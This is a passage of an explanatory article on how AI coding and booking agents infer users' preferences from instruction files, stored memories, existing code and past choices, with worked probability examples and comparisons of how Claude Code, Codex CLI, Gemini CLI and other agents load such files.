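# How AI agents infer user preferences from workspaces, interaction history and memory

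## What an agent can read before it acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands, searching and making bookings. After each action, it reads the result before choosing the next one. People leave out many details when they give an agent a task, so the agent has to infer them from the text around the request. That text can include existing code and documents, files of standing instructions, old conversations, and notes that the software saved about the user. Some of it may suggest preferences that the user no longer has or never had.

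A developer at a small online shop might type "add a CSV export to the orders page" to a coding agent. (CSV is a plain-text table format that spreadsheet programs can open.) Her request specifies the format and the page, but not how the new code should log its progress, what should happen when an order cannot be exported, which file the code belongs in, or whether the change should come with tests. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes that it expects agents to fill in such details themselves while keeping real-world side effects under control.

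The agent has several places to look. Suppose they contain the following:

| Source | Logging | An order that fails to export | File layout | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Instruction file (AGENTS.md) | "Report progress with print()" | nothing | nothing | "Run the tests before committing" |
| Stored memory | nothing | nothing | nothing | "The user does not want tests" |
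| Earlier conversation | nothing | a pasted comment: "just skip any order that fails" | nothing | nothing |
| Existing code | every module calls a logging library | both existing exports stop and show an error | one file per format, in a folder named exports | one test file per export |

Only the file layout is free of conflict. The code doesn't match the instruction file on logging or the memory on tests, and the pasted comment conflicts with both existing exports. The line about running the tests helps little because it doesn't specify whether the agent should write new ones.

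### How text reaches the model

Before each step, the agent software assembles an input and sends it to the model, which has no other view of the project. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first such input from 1,886 releases of five coding agents. The input usually has a top-level field of instructions (the system prompt), an ordered list of messages, and definitions of the tools the model may use. Each message has a role. System messages carry instructions from whoever built the application, user messages carry what the user typed, and assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies. The result of an action comes back as tool output. For example, if the agent opens orders.py, the text of that file arrives this way.

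The user's own words are a tiny part of what the agent reads. Paixão and colleagues recorded an opening input of 74,078 characters for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, of which 57,346 were tool definitions. The CSV request, at 35 characters, would be about 0.05% of that input. They ran the agent in an empty folder, so the total included no project instructions or code.

Some of the maker's instructions cover the kind of detail the developer left unspecified. In 186 of the 493 Claude Code releases in the study, Anthropic told the model not to add comments to code unless the user asked for them. Since release 2.1.154, it has told the model to match the comment density of the existing code. The developer could therefore type the same request before and after an update and get a differently commented export.

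A project's instruction file and its existing code reach the model in different ways. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) shows that Claude Code puts the instruction file, CLAUDE.md, into a user message directly after the system prompt, with a preamble telling the model to follow the contents exactly. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, also puts its instruction file, AGENTS.md, into a user message, but without the emphatic preamble. Existing code reaches the model only if the agent opens the file, and then as tool output. The model therefore sees the line about print() as an instruction from the first step, but doesn't see the logging calls that contradict it until the agent opens the code that contains them.

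Model developers also train models to rank text by its role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, gives tool output no authority by default, so that a command planted in a web page cannot take over an agent. It makes an exception for coding, because a user who asks for a feature implicitly wants the agent to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, even when the agent reads them through a tool. A series of logging calls contains no instructions, so the exception doesn't cover it, and the agent has to infer the rule from the calls. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec*; the main changes listed concern teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of a model's abilities.

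A message's role doesn't reliably show who wrote the text in it. Under OpenAI's definition, the user role covers what end users type, but it also serves as "a catch-all" for any other data that the company wants to give the model. Paixão and colleagues found that Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, the coding agents of Google and Alibaba, add their own text to user messages. Both also sometimes insert an assistant message that no model generated, thanking the user for the context. People also paste in text that others wrote. The comment about skipping failed orders came from a colleague, but it arrived under the developer's role, like everything else she sent.

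### What survives the end of a session

A model gets general knowledge from training but retains nothing from an ordinary session, so it has no trace of a conversation that took place last week. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes language models as stateless for this reason. The agent software must therefore rebuild the relevant context and send it again before every step. Ark, the paper's research prototype, sends a summary of the files it has read and the searches it has run, plus a full record of only the four most recent steps.

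Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that an application built on Claude sends the whole conversation with each request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, so an agent can't use it to look up what a user said last week.

Anything that lasts longer than a session has to come from a file or a database. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each session begins with a fresh context window (the text that the model can take in at once). Knowledge carries over between sessions through instruction files that people write and notes that Claude writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Products differ in which files and notes they load and when, but in all of them a developer has to repeat any explanation that the software didn't save.

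An agent can also lose access to earlier text within a session. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

### Retrieval

A repository or a store of memories may be too large to give to the model in full. Retrieval selects a few items from it. *The Missing Complement* (2026) describes the standard method for code, in which software splits the repository into small units, such as functions or blocks of lines, and scores each unit separately by its relevance to a query. The score often comes from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

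Stored memories can go through the same process. In one set-up in *TellOnce* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can learn from a single correction, the store held 121 records, and the software inserted at most five for each task.

Searching by similarity to the request is a poor way to find preferences that the request doesn't mention. A search on "add a CSV export to the orders page" will probably find the existing exports, which show the file layout. But a note about logging or tests has almost nothing in common with that request, so it could easily rank sixth when the search returns only five results.

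Coding agents also search a project themselves, opening one file after another, so what they learn about it depends on where they look. Some start with a map of the project. Of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* (2026), only Aider builds a ranked map, which lists the symbols in the code (such as functions and classes) by relevance to the conversation. By default, the map is limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Loading the whole project would not solve the problem, even when it fits in the model's input. *The Missing Complement* cites several studies in which language models overlooked relevant content as their input grew.

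### Stated, remembered and inferred preferences

If the developer adds "and use the logging library" to her request, she has stated a preference. The line in AGENTS.md is also a stated preference, but it comes from whoever wrote the file and applies to everyone who works on the project. A remembered preference is something a person said earlier that software saved and now gives the agent. An inferred preference is one the agent works out without being told. For example, the agent might open six modules, find logging calls in all of them, and conclude that the new module should have them too. A preference inferred from existing code or documents, as in this example, is an inferred convention.

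In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, a study of how people react to such conclusions about themselves, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) draw much the same line between memory and inference. They define memory as a piece of earlier input that a system extracts and brings back, word for word or in paraphrase, and inference as the act of concluding something the person did not say. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave. The system can store the fact that she asked for this. From the request, a model could also plausibly infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and the state of her health, none of which she mentioned.

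Real products blur the distinction between facts about the user and the model's inferences. Claude Code's notes can record how the model interpreted a correction, so an inference may be stored as if it were a fact. The same note, "The user does not want tests", could be the developer's own sentence or a summary of one evening when she deleted a test file.

Instruction files have the same weakness. Anthropic's /init command analyses a codebase and writes the conventions it finds into a CLAUDE.md file. Xu and Wu observe that a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command but describes how the code looked when someone wrote the line. So /init turns inferred conventions into stated instructions, and unless a person checks the file, nobody has asked for them.

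### Three ways to get a preference wrong

An outdated preference was once correct but no longer holds. The shop's team used print() when someone wrote AGENTS.md, but later moved to a logging library without updating the line that called for print(). Xu and Wu open with the same example. An agent that follows the line writes an export whose messages never reach the log.

The memory about tests comes from a throwaway script. The developer told the agent not to bother with tests for that script, and she would say the same for the next throwaway script. The software saved her remark without mentioning the script. Applied to the orders page, the memory becomes an overgeneralized preference, meaning a real preference applied outside its scope (the people, projects, tasks and period it covers).

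A misattributed preference is one credited to someone who does not hold it. The developer pasted in a comment from a warehouse colleague who wanted failed orders skipped, and she did so to argue with it. If the agent takes the comment for her own view, the new export will silently drop orders and still look complete. Of the three mistakes, this one is probably the most damaging, and the hardest to spot in a quick review.

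Since scope includes a time period, an outdated preference is, strictly speaking, also out of scope. It has a separate name because the fix is different. Someone should delete the line about print(), but the note about tests is still useful and only needs its missing half restored. The warehouse comment needs its author's name. Unless the software labels each item with a date, a task and a source, they will all look equally current to the model and seem to come from the developer.

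### The same structure in a travel booking

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, study assistants that act by calling functions with blanks to fill in. One example, "Book a flight for my trip", gives no origin, destination or price. A lasting preference cannot supply the destination or date, because these change with every request. It can supply the price range and cabin class, because these concern how the person likes things done. In the CSV request, the orders page is likewise what the developer wants, while logging, layout and tests are how she wants it done.

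A travel assistant has counterparts to most of the coding agent's sources. A profile with the line "always an aisle seat" serves as an instruction file, and the record of past bookings corresponds to existing code. Yoon and colleagues sort their test cases by how much that record contains. If economy class appears repeatedly, the assistant can copy the value. If it appears once, the choice may have been a habit or an accident, and the assistant needs support from other choices. In the hardest cases, the value never appears. Their traveller has booked a cheap restaurant, toured a free attraction and rented a compact car, but has never booked a flight through the assistant. The assistant must first estimate from the whole history how likely the traveller is to prefer low cost, and then use that estimate to choose a cabin class.

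All three errors can occur in this setting. Someone who flew economy as a student and now pays for more legroom has an outdated preference on record. If someone flies economy on holiday and business class at her employer's expense, the assistant may overgeneralize from one kind of trip to the other. If a father books his daughter's trips through his own account, the assistant may mistake her budget for his. Yoon and colleagues designed their benchmark to leave out most such cases. They assume that one person is behind every session and that the person's preference persists across sessions, and the conflicting choices they include are always in the minority. These assumptions are reasonable for isolating the inference problem, but neither holds for a family's travel account.

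A booking is also harder to undo than a code change, which a developer can read and reject. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a plan, writes "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", and asks for corrections before it buys anything. Nothing in the user's message suggests a preference for non-stop flights, and the example includes no history or stored memory. The assistant is guessing from what people generally prefer, in line with OpenAI's rule that a model should by default assume users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person.

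## What surroundings can and cannot reveal about a preference, in theory

A repository or a record of past bookings gives an agent evidence beyond what most people prefer, because somebody presumably had reasons for the choices it contains. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) developed a method for inferring preferences from this kind of evidence. They argue that people have already arranged the places where they live and work to suit themselves, so the arrangement is evidence of what they want.

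In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. The vase is still unbroken, even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time and many ways of crossing it would have knocked the vase over. She was probably taking care to avoid it, so the robot should avoid it too.

### From an unbroken vase to a preference

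The method starts with candidate descriptions of what Alice wants. Each is a list of weights, written θ, on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone has reached a particular door. For any given θ, the algorithm works out how Alice would probably have behaved over the last T steps. It assumes that she is noisily rational: she nearly always picks the better action when the difference is large, and picks almost at random when it is small. Some of the resulting histories end with the room as the robot finds it. Their probabilities add up to

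p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every history τ that ends in s₀,

where s₀ is the state the robot observes. The probability of one history is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the chance that Alice takes that action and the chance that the room then changes in that way. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes p(s₀ | θ) largest, and combines those weights with the ones in Alice's explicit request. The robot plans with the total.

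Here is an example of the sum with invented numbers. Suppose Alice would break the vase on one walk in five if she is indifferent to vases, and on one walk in a hundred if she cares about them. After ten walks, the probability that the vase is still whole is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 if she is indifferent and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if she cares. An unbroken vase is therefore about eight times as likely if she cares.

In the simulated room, a robot that followed only the request walked over the vase, and a robot that used the inferred weights went around it. Robots with a cruder rule, which penalized changes to the room, also went around it. That rule failed in another test, where a toy train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery. One of two batteries had already been used, and the train was still running. When told only to reach the purple door, the robots that avoided change left the remaining battery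 alone, and the train stopped. Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and its robot delivered the battery.

The formula also shows when surroundings carry no information about a preference. In a third room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. When the robot knew where Alice had started, the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke this one on the way to its own goal. When it had to allow for every possible starting point, it also considered routes past the vase, and avoided it. Similar cases are common in software projects. If no module in the online shop has ever handled a card number, the absence of card numbers from the logs is no evidence that the developer would object to one there.

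Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot knows exactly how the room responds to every action, and the researchers chose the features by hand. The robot also needs a value for T, how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what to avoid but gets worse at finding tasks Alice wants done. If Alice has had only a few minutes, two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples picked, but if she has had all day, they suggest that she doesn't much care.

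*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these assumptions by training neural networks to find the features and to run the simulation backward from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a simulated running animal balanced on its front leg, the program learned to balance that way fairly well. A much simpler rule that rewarded the program for keeping the state similar to the snapshot did better on some tasks. For running backward, it scored 12,443 from one snapshot, against 5,730 for the full method. But on balancing a pendulum, it scored 6 against the full method's 303, out of about 1,000. Imitating the snapshot can therefore work very well, but it can fail badly when the snapshot alone doesn't show how that state came about.

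### Reading any act as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the state of the world as one case of something more general. Whatever a person does, she could have done something else. An observer who knows what the alternatives were, and what each would have led to, can treat the act as a choice and work back to the preference behind it. In the simplest case, the probability that she picks option c from a set of options C is

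P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C.

Here r(c) is how much she values the outcome of option c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. The observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible r by the probability of the observed choice under that r, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

Some options in C are easy to overlook. A person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence against whatever it was about to do. Clean carpet beside a paved path suggests that people chose to walk on the path. A request is also a choice among the things a person could have said. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Similarly, the developer who asked for a CSV export and mentioned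 no exceptions gave some evidence that she expects nothing unusual.

Preferences can be inferred from behavior even when people choose imperfectly. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, did this accurately, although they had to assume that the behavior was close to optimal. Researchers still use the approach with language models. *Where and What* (2026) treats a shopper as a rational agent and infers which item she wants from what she asks, as her preferences change during the conversation.

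### Ten modules

For example, a project might have ten modules, nine that use a logging library and one that uses print(), and a user asks an agent to write an eleventh. Before looking at the existing modules, the agent considers her equally likely to prefer logging or print(). We also assume that a module matches its author's preference with probability 0.8, which the formula above gives when β times the difference in value between the two options is about 1.4.

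If the user wrote all ten modules and chose independently each time, each of the nine logging modules is four times as likely under a preference for logging (0.8 against 0.2), and the one print() module is four times as likely under a preference for print(). The odds are 4⁹ ÷ 4 = 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1 in favor of logging.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the choices are independent once the preference is fixed. Jeon and colleagues state this condition for their own formula for combining evidence. The condition often fails in code, because people start a new module by copying an old one. If the user chose logging once, in a template, and the nine modules are copies of it, she made only two choices, one for logging and one for print(), and the odds are 1 to 1.

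It also matters who wrote each module. If colleagues wrote the nine modules and the user wrote only the one with print(), the nine are not evidence of her own taste. The odds that she prefers logging are then 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2. An agent that counts all ten modules as hers will attribute her colleagues' preference for logging to her with near certainty.

| How the ten modules came about | Odds of logging to print() | Probability that she prefers logging |
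|---|---|---|
| The user made ten separate choices | 65,536 to 1 | 0.99998 |
| The user made one choice for nine copies, and one for the print module | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| The user wrote only the print module | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |

An agent will rarely know which row applies, and even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If the agent allows one chance in ten that the nine modules came from one template, the odds drop from 65,536 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. Even one chance in a hundred brings them down to about 18 to 1. This happens because nine separate decisions would be somewhat unlikely to all match, while copies of a single decision would match anyway. Uniform code therefore makes copying more likely, as well as a preference for logging. Past a certain point, counting more modules adds almost nothing, and the agent would learn more from finding out where they came from. Version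 control helps because it records who committed each line, but that person may not have decided anything. The nine modules may also have been written by a coding agent that copied its own first attempt.

In the third row's case, a developer who prefers print() may still want her new module to match the other nine, because her colleagues will have to maintain it. Although the nine modules are poor evidence of her taste, they are quite good evidence of what the project expects, which is often more useful for a coding agent to know.

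The calculation gives the confidence that the evidence would justify, so it can serve as a standard for judging how coding agents behave, even though they don't do this calculation when they read a repository.

### A preference two years old

The ten-module calculation treats all choices as equally recent. But if the probability that a preference lasts through any given month is 0.95, the probability that it lasts 24 months is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29.

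A lapsed preference hasn't necessarily reversed. If lapsing leaves logging and print() equally likely, an agent that still goes by the two-year-old preference is right with probability 0.29 plus half of 0.71, or about 0.65. Suppose the nine logging modules are two years old, each a separate choice by the user, and the print module is from this week. The agent can be nearly certain that she preferred logging two years ago, but the probability that she prefers it today is 0.65 before the agent considers the new module. The new module divides the odds by four, lowering the probability to about 0.31, so one recent choice outweighs nine old ones.

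The result depends heavily on the survival rate, and nobody has a good general figure for it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a memory system in which confidence in a preference falls exponentially from the last time something confirmed it. The system uses a rate of 0.01 per day for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a context and 0.5 for passing ones, so confidence halves in about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively. At the slowest rate, less than 0.001 of the original confidence would remain after two years, compared with 0.29 in the example above. The researchers chose these rates because they worked best for their system in simulated conversations, so the rates don't measure how quickly people change their minds.

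A constant rate of change is also a simplification, because teams tend to change conventions all at once, on the day they adopt a new library. If an agent finds the commit that made the switch, it no longer has to estimate from elapsed time whether the convention has changed.

### Habits, constraints and defaults that nobody chose

The reasoning so far treats a choice as a noisy sign of what someone wants. Habit is harder to handle than noise. A developer who learned to program with print() may type it without considering alternatives. If her modules match her real preference with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, a nine-to-one split among them gives odds of only about 26 to 1, and at 0.5 it gives no information. Habit also biases her choices in the same direction every time, so a longer record of her work would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

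Constraints limit what a person can choose, so a robot that is wrong about the available options can misread the person's preferences. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that took the mess for his taste would keep the room messy. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about what a person could have chosen. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the shopper buys the smaller, more expensive one because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

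Freedman and colleagues then simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a robot had to learn from a person's route. In each class of error they tried, the median loss was zero, because the robot usually ended up with the same plan anyway. But the worst losses were severe. In the most extreme case, the robot mistook the person's best available option for the worst possible one and learned the opposite of what she wanted.

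In this formula, a constraint can change the odds even when the files look identical. If the logging library wouldn't install on the machine that runs the print module, print() was the only option there. Its probability was then 1 whatever the user preferred, so that module drops out of the calculation and the odds for logging rise to 4⁹, or 262,144 to 1. If instead a company rule required logging in the other nine modules, those nine drop out and the odds for logging become 1 to 4.

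Defaults also reveal little about preferences. Every file in a project may have the code formatter's default line length, and nobody on the team may ever have opened its settings. They could have changed it, so leaving it alone is weak evidence that they don't mind it, but not that they would object to another length. People can also care about something that no action of theirs produced. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did nothing to put there. Their algorithm would miss that preference.

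Lindner and colleagues also point out that their model assumes one person shaped the environment, although in any realistic setting many people did, each limited by what the others were doing. A shared repository, for example, contains many compromises that no single contributor would have chosen.

Finally, preferences inferred from surroundings tend to favor leaving things alone, while a request is usually for a change. Shah and colleagues handled this conflict by adding the two sets of weights and tuning the balance between them for each method. They suggest that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

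### When to act and when to ask

A question costs the user time and attention. If her answer will settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the question.

Suppose answering a question takes the developer one minute. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance it has the wrong logging style, which would take her three minutes to fix. The expected loss from acting is 0.6 minutes, less than the minute a question would take, so it should go ahead. It is more confident about failed orders, with only a 5% chance of being wrong, but an export that silently drops orders could take up two hours of her time. The expected loss is six minutes, so it should ask. An agent with a fixed rule, such as "act when at least 90% sure", would get both decisions wrong. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Value of Information*. They argue that confidence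 thresholds need tuning for each task and that other existing methods fail to account for how much is at stake.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a fuller version in 1999 for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted its help and compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. This comparison produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds change with the situation. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting is higher. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) makes a related point about long tasks, citing older research in which the timing of an interruption affected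 how disruptive it was.

An answer can also be wrong, or the agent can misread it. Hossain and colleagues prove a version of the rule for deciding whether an apparent change of preference is genuine. Asking is worthwhile when the loss from asking, as a fraction of the loss from an error, plus the chance of a wrong or misread answer is less than the chance of error without asking. For the failed orders, a question takes one minute and an error takes 120, so the fraction is about 0.008. If the chance of a wrong or misread answer is 2%, the total is 0.028, which is below the 0.05 chance of error without asking. If that chance is 5%, the total is 0.058, and asking is not worthwhile.

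Sometimes the user will correct a mistake without being asked. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for this in their rule, which has an agent ask only if the net value of asking exceeds the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. The two-hour loss assumes that the developer doesn't notice the dropped orders. If she were sure to spot them in review and could fix them in three minutes, the expected loss would be 0.15 minutes, and the agent should just write the export.

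In a test on household planning, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied around six percentage points more than a system that always asked. A language model played the user, so the results show that the rule can work when the burdens are known, but not how much an interruption burdens a real person. General-purpose reasoning models did worse, and asked for clarification less often when the researchers let them reason more.

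Asking a question is also of limited use when the user hasn't formed a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as eliciting the ones they already have. The developer may never have thought about what an export should do when one order fails. She might need to see how skipping that order would affect the month's accounts before she could decide.

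## How current agents load instruction files and memories, and what order they promise

A developer can write down a preference for her agent, but the agent software determines whether the text reaches the model, when, and in which message. OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their command-line agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source code, so *Harness Engineering*, which compares the source code of eleven agents, relied on a circulated snapshot. The study leaves out GitHub Copilot, but GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, provide documentation for it.

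### Finding and joining the files

| Agent | Loaded at the start | Added during the session | Message that carries the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | company-wide file, personal file, then project files from the outermost folder inward | files in subfolders and rules for particular paths, once the agent touches a matching file | user message after the system prompt |
| Codex CLI | personal file, then project files from the root down to the starting folder | none | user message |
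| Gemini CLI | personal file, then files in the workspace folders and their parents | files in and above any folder the agent opens | tool output for the later files; Google doesn't specify the role for the first ones |
| GitHub Copilot | personal, repository and organization instructions | files for particular paths, where they apply | not specified |

Claude Code joins all the instruction files it finds, and Anthropic says none of them replaces another. If the developer starts it in the orders folder of the shop's repository, the CLAUDE.md at the root comes before the one in orders, and a private CLAUDE.local.md comes last within its folder. A team can also tie a rule to certain paths, so that "one file per format" loads only when the agent works with a file in exports.

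Claude Code also strips certain comments from the file before the model sees it. If a maintainer marks the print() line as outdated in an HTML comment on its own line, colleagues who open the file see the warning, but the model sees the print() line without it.

In June 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md. Later versions do, but by default only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the starting folder or above it. The online shop has only an AGENTS.md. If the developer adds a CLAUDE.local.md with the single line "Use the logging library", she gets the logging she wanted, but Claude Code stops reading the team's file for her, including its instruction to run the tests before committing. She can change a setting so that Claude Code reads both files, but only if she notices that it has stopped reading AGENTS.md.

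OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex loads at most one file from each folder and stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. Files nearer the starting folder come later, and OpenAI intends them to override earlier ones. A very long file at the root could therefore use up the limit and keep out a file meant to override it.

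According to a guide to the AGENTS.md format on Mintlify, a documentation host, the AGENTS.md closest to the code being edited takes precedence. The guide adds that Codex follows this rule, so a file in packages/api governs work inside that package. But OpenAI says Codex searches only as far down as the folder where the session starts. If the developer starts the session at the root, Codex won't automatically load the file in packages/api, even while editing that package, though the model may still find and open it.

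Documentation can also describe behavior that the code does not yet have. In August 2025, a change to Codex titled *read all AGENTS.md up to git root* made it load every AGENTS.md between the starting folder and the top of the repository. The documentation already described this behavior, but Codex had been loading only the first file it found, so anyone who had split their instructions between two of these files was getting the instructions from only one.

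Gemini CLI makes this kind of gap easier to spot. Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* describes a counter at the bottom of the screen that shows how many files are loaded, and a command, /memory show, that prints their combined text. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual, Pro and Ultra accounts on June 18, 2026, according to its *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, but promised in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) to keep it available through paid API keys. The successor, Antigravity CLI, reads AGENTS.md and still accepts an old GEMINI.md, according to the *Antigravity CLI* page from Flutter, Google's app-development toolkit, so users can keep their written preferences when they switch.

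Some of the other agents in *Harness Engineering* stop at the first file they find. Hermes, from Nous Research, looks for its own file, then AGENTS.md, then CLAUDE.md, then a rival editor's rules file. OpenHands reads several agents' formats at once. Suppose a team has updated its AGENTS.md to require the logging library, but an old CLAUDE.md beside it still says to use print(). Hermes would load AGENTS.md, while Claude Code would load CLAUDE.md by default. Two colleagues using these agents on the same repository would therefore start with conflicting instructions.

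Hermes also scans each file for signs of prompt injection (text planted to take over an agent) and blocks the whole file if it finds any. A false alarm would block every preference in that file.

### The message that carries them

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the order of the messages in OpenAI's Codex. Codex starts with a developer message about the sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. If the user has written "developer instructions" in the configuration file, config.toml, a second developer message contains them. A user message then contains the joined AGENTS.md files, and another briefly describes the working folder. The user's request comes last.

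Bolin ranks the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. A programmer can therefore raise the priority of her own preference by moving it. "Use the logging library" has user priority in her personal AGENTS.md and developer priority in config.toml. Claude Code has a launch option that has a similar effect by adding text to the system prompt. Moving the instruction adds no evidence about what she wants. By the stated order, a line she put in config.toml a year ago also outranks the request she typed a minute ago.

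The most specific instructions, those in subfolders, can end up in the weakest position. *Harness Engineering* found that Gemini CLI delivers subfolder files through tool output, and that Hermes attaches them to the results of the agent's actions. Hermes does this to save money, because a provider can reuse its earlier computation only while the beginning of the input stays unchanged, and inserting a new file near the top would make the next step more expensive. The coding exception to the rule on tool output in OpenAI's *Model Spec* would cover an AGENTS.md file that arrives this way, but it applies to OpenAI's models, and Gemini CLI runs Google's.

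When a conversation nears the model's context limit, most of these agents replace the older part with a summary. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and inserts it again, but Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost. Suppose the file asks for print() and the developer says at the start, "ignore that line and use the logging library." Claude Code will reload the file's instruction word for word, but it will retain her exception only if the summary includes it. Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven, reduces this risk by putting the user's earlier messages back alongside the summary.

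### What the memory features save

*Harness Engineering* compares stored memories by who writes them and who checks them. In Claude Code, the model writes them as it works, without needing anyone's approval. Anthropic lists four kinds: the user's role and working preferences, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, project decisions that the code doesn't reveal, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. The model is supposed to skip anything that it could learn from the code or that a CLAUDE.md file already covers.

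At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index of notes, whichever is less. The notes are in separate files, which the model opens when they seem relevant. None of the eleven agents uses embeddings as its main way of finding memories. A note about tests can therefore reach the model without resembling the words "CSV export", but it needs an informative line in the index.

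Each repository has its own folder of notes, stored on one machine. If the developer wrote her throwaway script in its own repository, the agent will never load the note about tests when it works on the shop's code. If she wrote the script inside the shop's repository, the note will be there the next time she asks for an export. The agent separates notes by repository because software can detect repositories easily, but she meant this note to apply only to throwaway scripts.

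The feature is on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. The notes are ordinary text files that she can read, edit or delete, and she can turn the feature off for one project or all of them. Claude Code also records when the model wrote each note. This date shows how recent the wording is, although Anthropic says it shows how current the fact is. If the model shortens an old note, the date will presumably move forward even though the preference is no newer.

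Codex's memories are off by default, and OpenAI's *Memories* states that they were unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch. To create them, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while. A model then extracts what looks useful, and a separate agent with no network access merges the results into a set of files. Users can choose a different model for each step. The personal blog post *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests a fast model for extraction and a more capable one for merging.

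The merged files include supporting evidence from earlier conversations, which could help someone trace a strange memory to its source. OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits as the main control, because Codex generates these files itself. Users can instead choose, for each conversation, whether it can use existing memories and whether it can add new ones. *Harness Engineering* reports that Codex ranks memories partly by how often it uses them. That seems a sensible way to save space, but a wrong memory that applies to every task would rank high.

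One setting keeps any conversation that used web search or certain outside tools from producing memories. This makes the agent less likely to mistake advice from a web page for the developer's preference. It would not have caught the warehouse colleague's comment about skipping failed orders, because the developer pasted that into the chat herself. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an optional feature that takes in much more material. Agents build memories from images of the user's screen, where much of the text may be other people's. Users can pause the feature from the menu bar.

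ChatGPT has its own memory system. Vaughan writes that users control it entirely through ChatGPT's settings, not Codex's configuration file. Someone who uses both products therefore has to check both places to remove an old preference.

In Gemini CLI, a background agent reads finished sessions and drafts changes to the saved memories, which wait in an inbox until the user accepts them. *Harness Engineering* found no other agent among the eleven with such a step. The model can also edit GEMINI.md or a private memory file directly, like any other file, without going through the inbox. In *Manage context and memory*, Google encourages users to tell the agent a fact once, in ordinary conversation, so that it remembers it.

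Saving a memory in a shared instruction file can make one person's preference look like the whole project's. OpenHands tells its model to record lasting facts in AGENTS.md. If a developer says she doesn't want tests for a script and the agent records this there, her next commit could share it with the whole team, whose agents would then treat it as a project rule. Claude Code and Codex avoid this by storing memories outside the repository, but colleagues then can't see or correct them. OpenAI asks teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or other shared documentation.

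### The promised order

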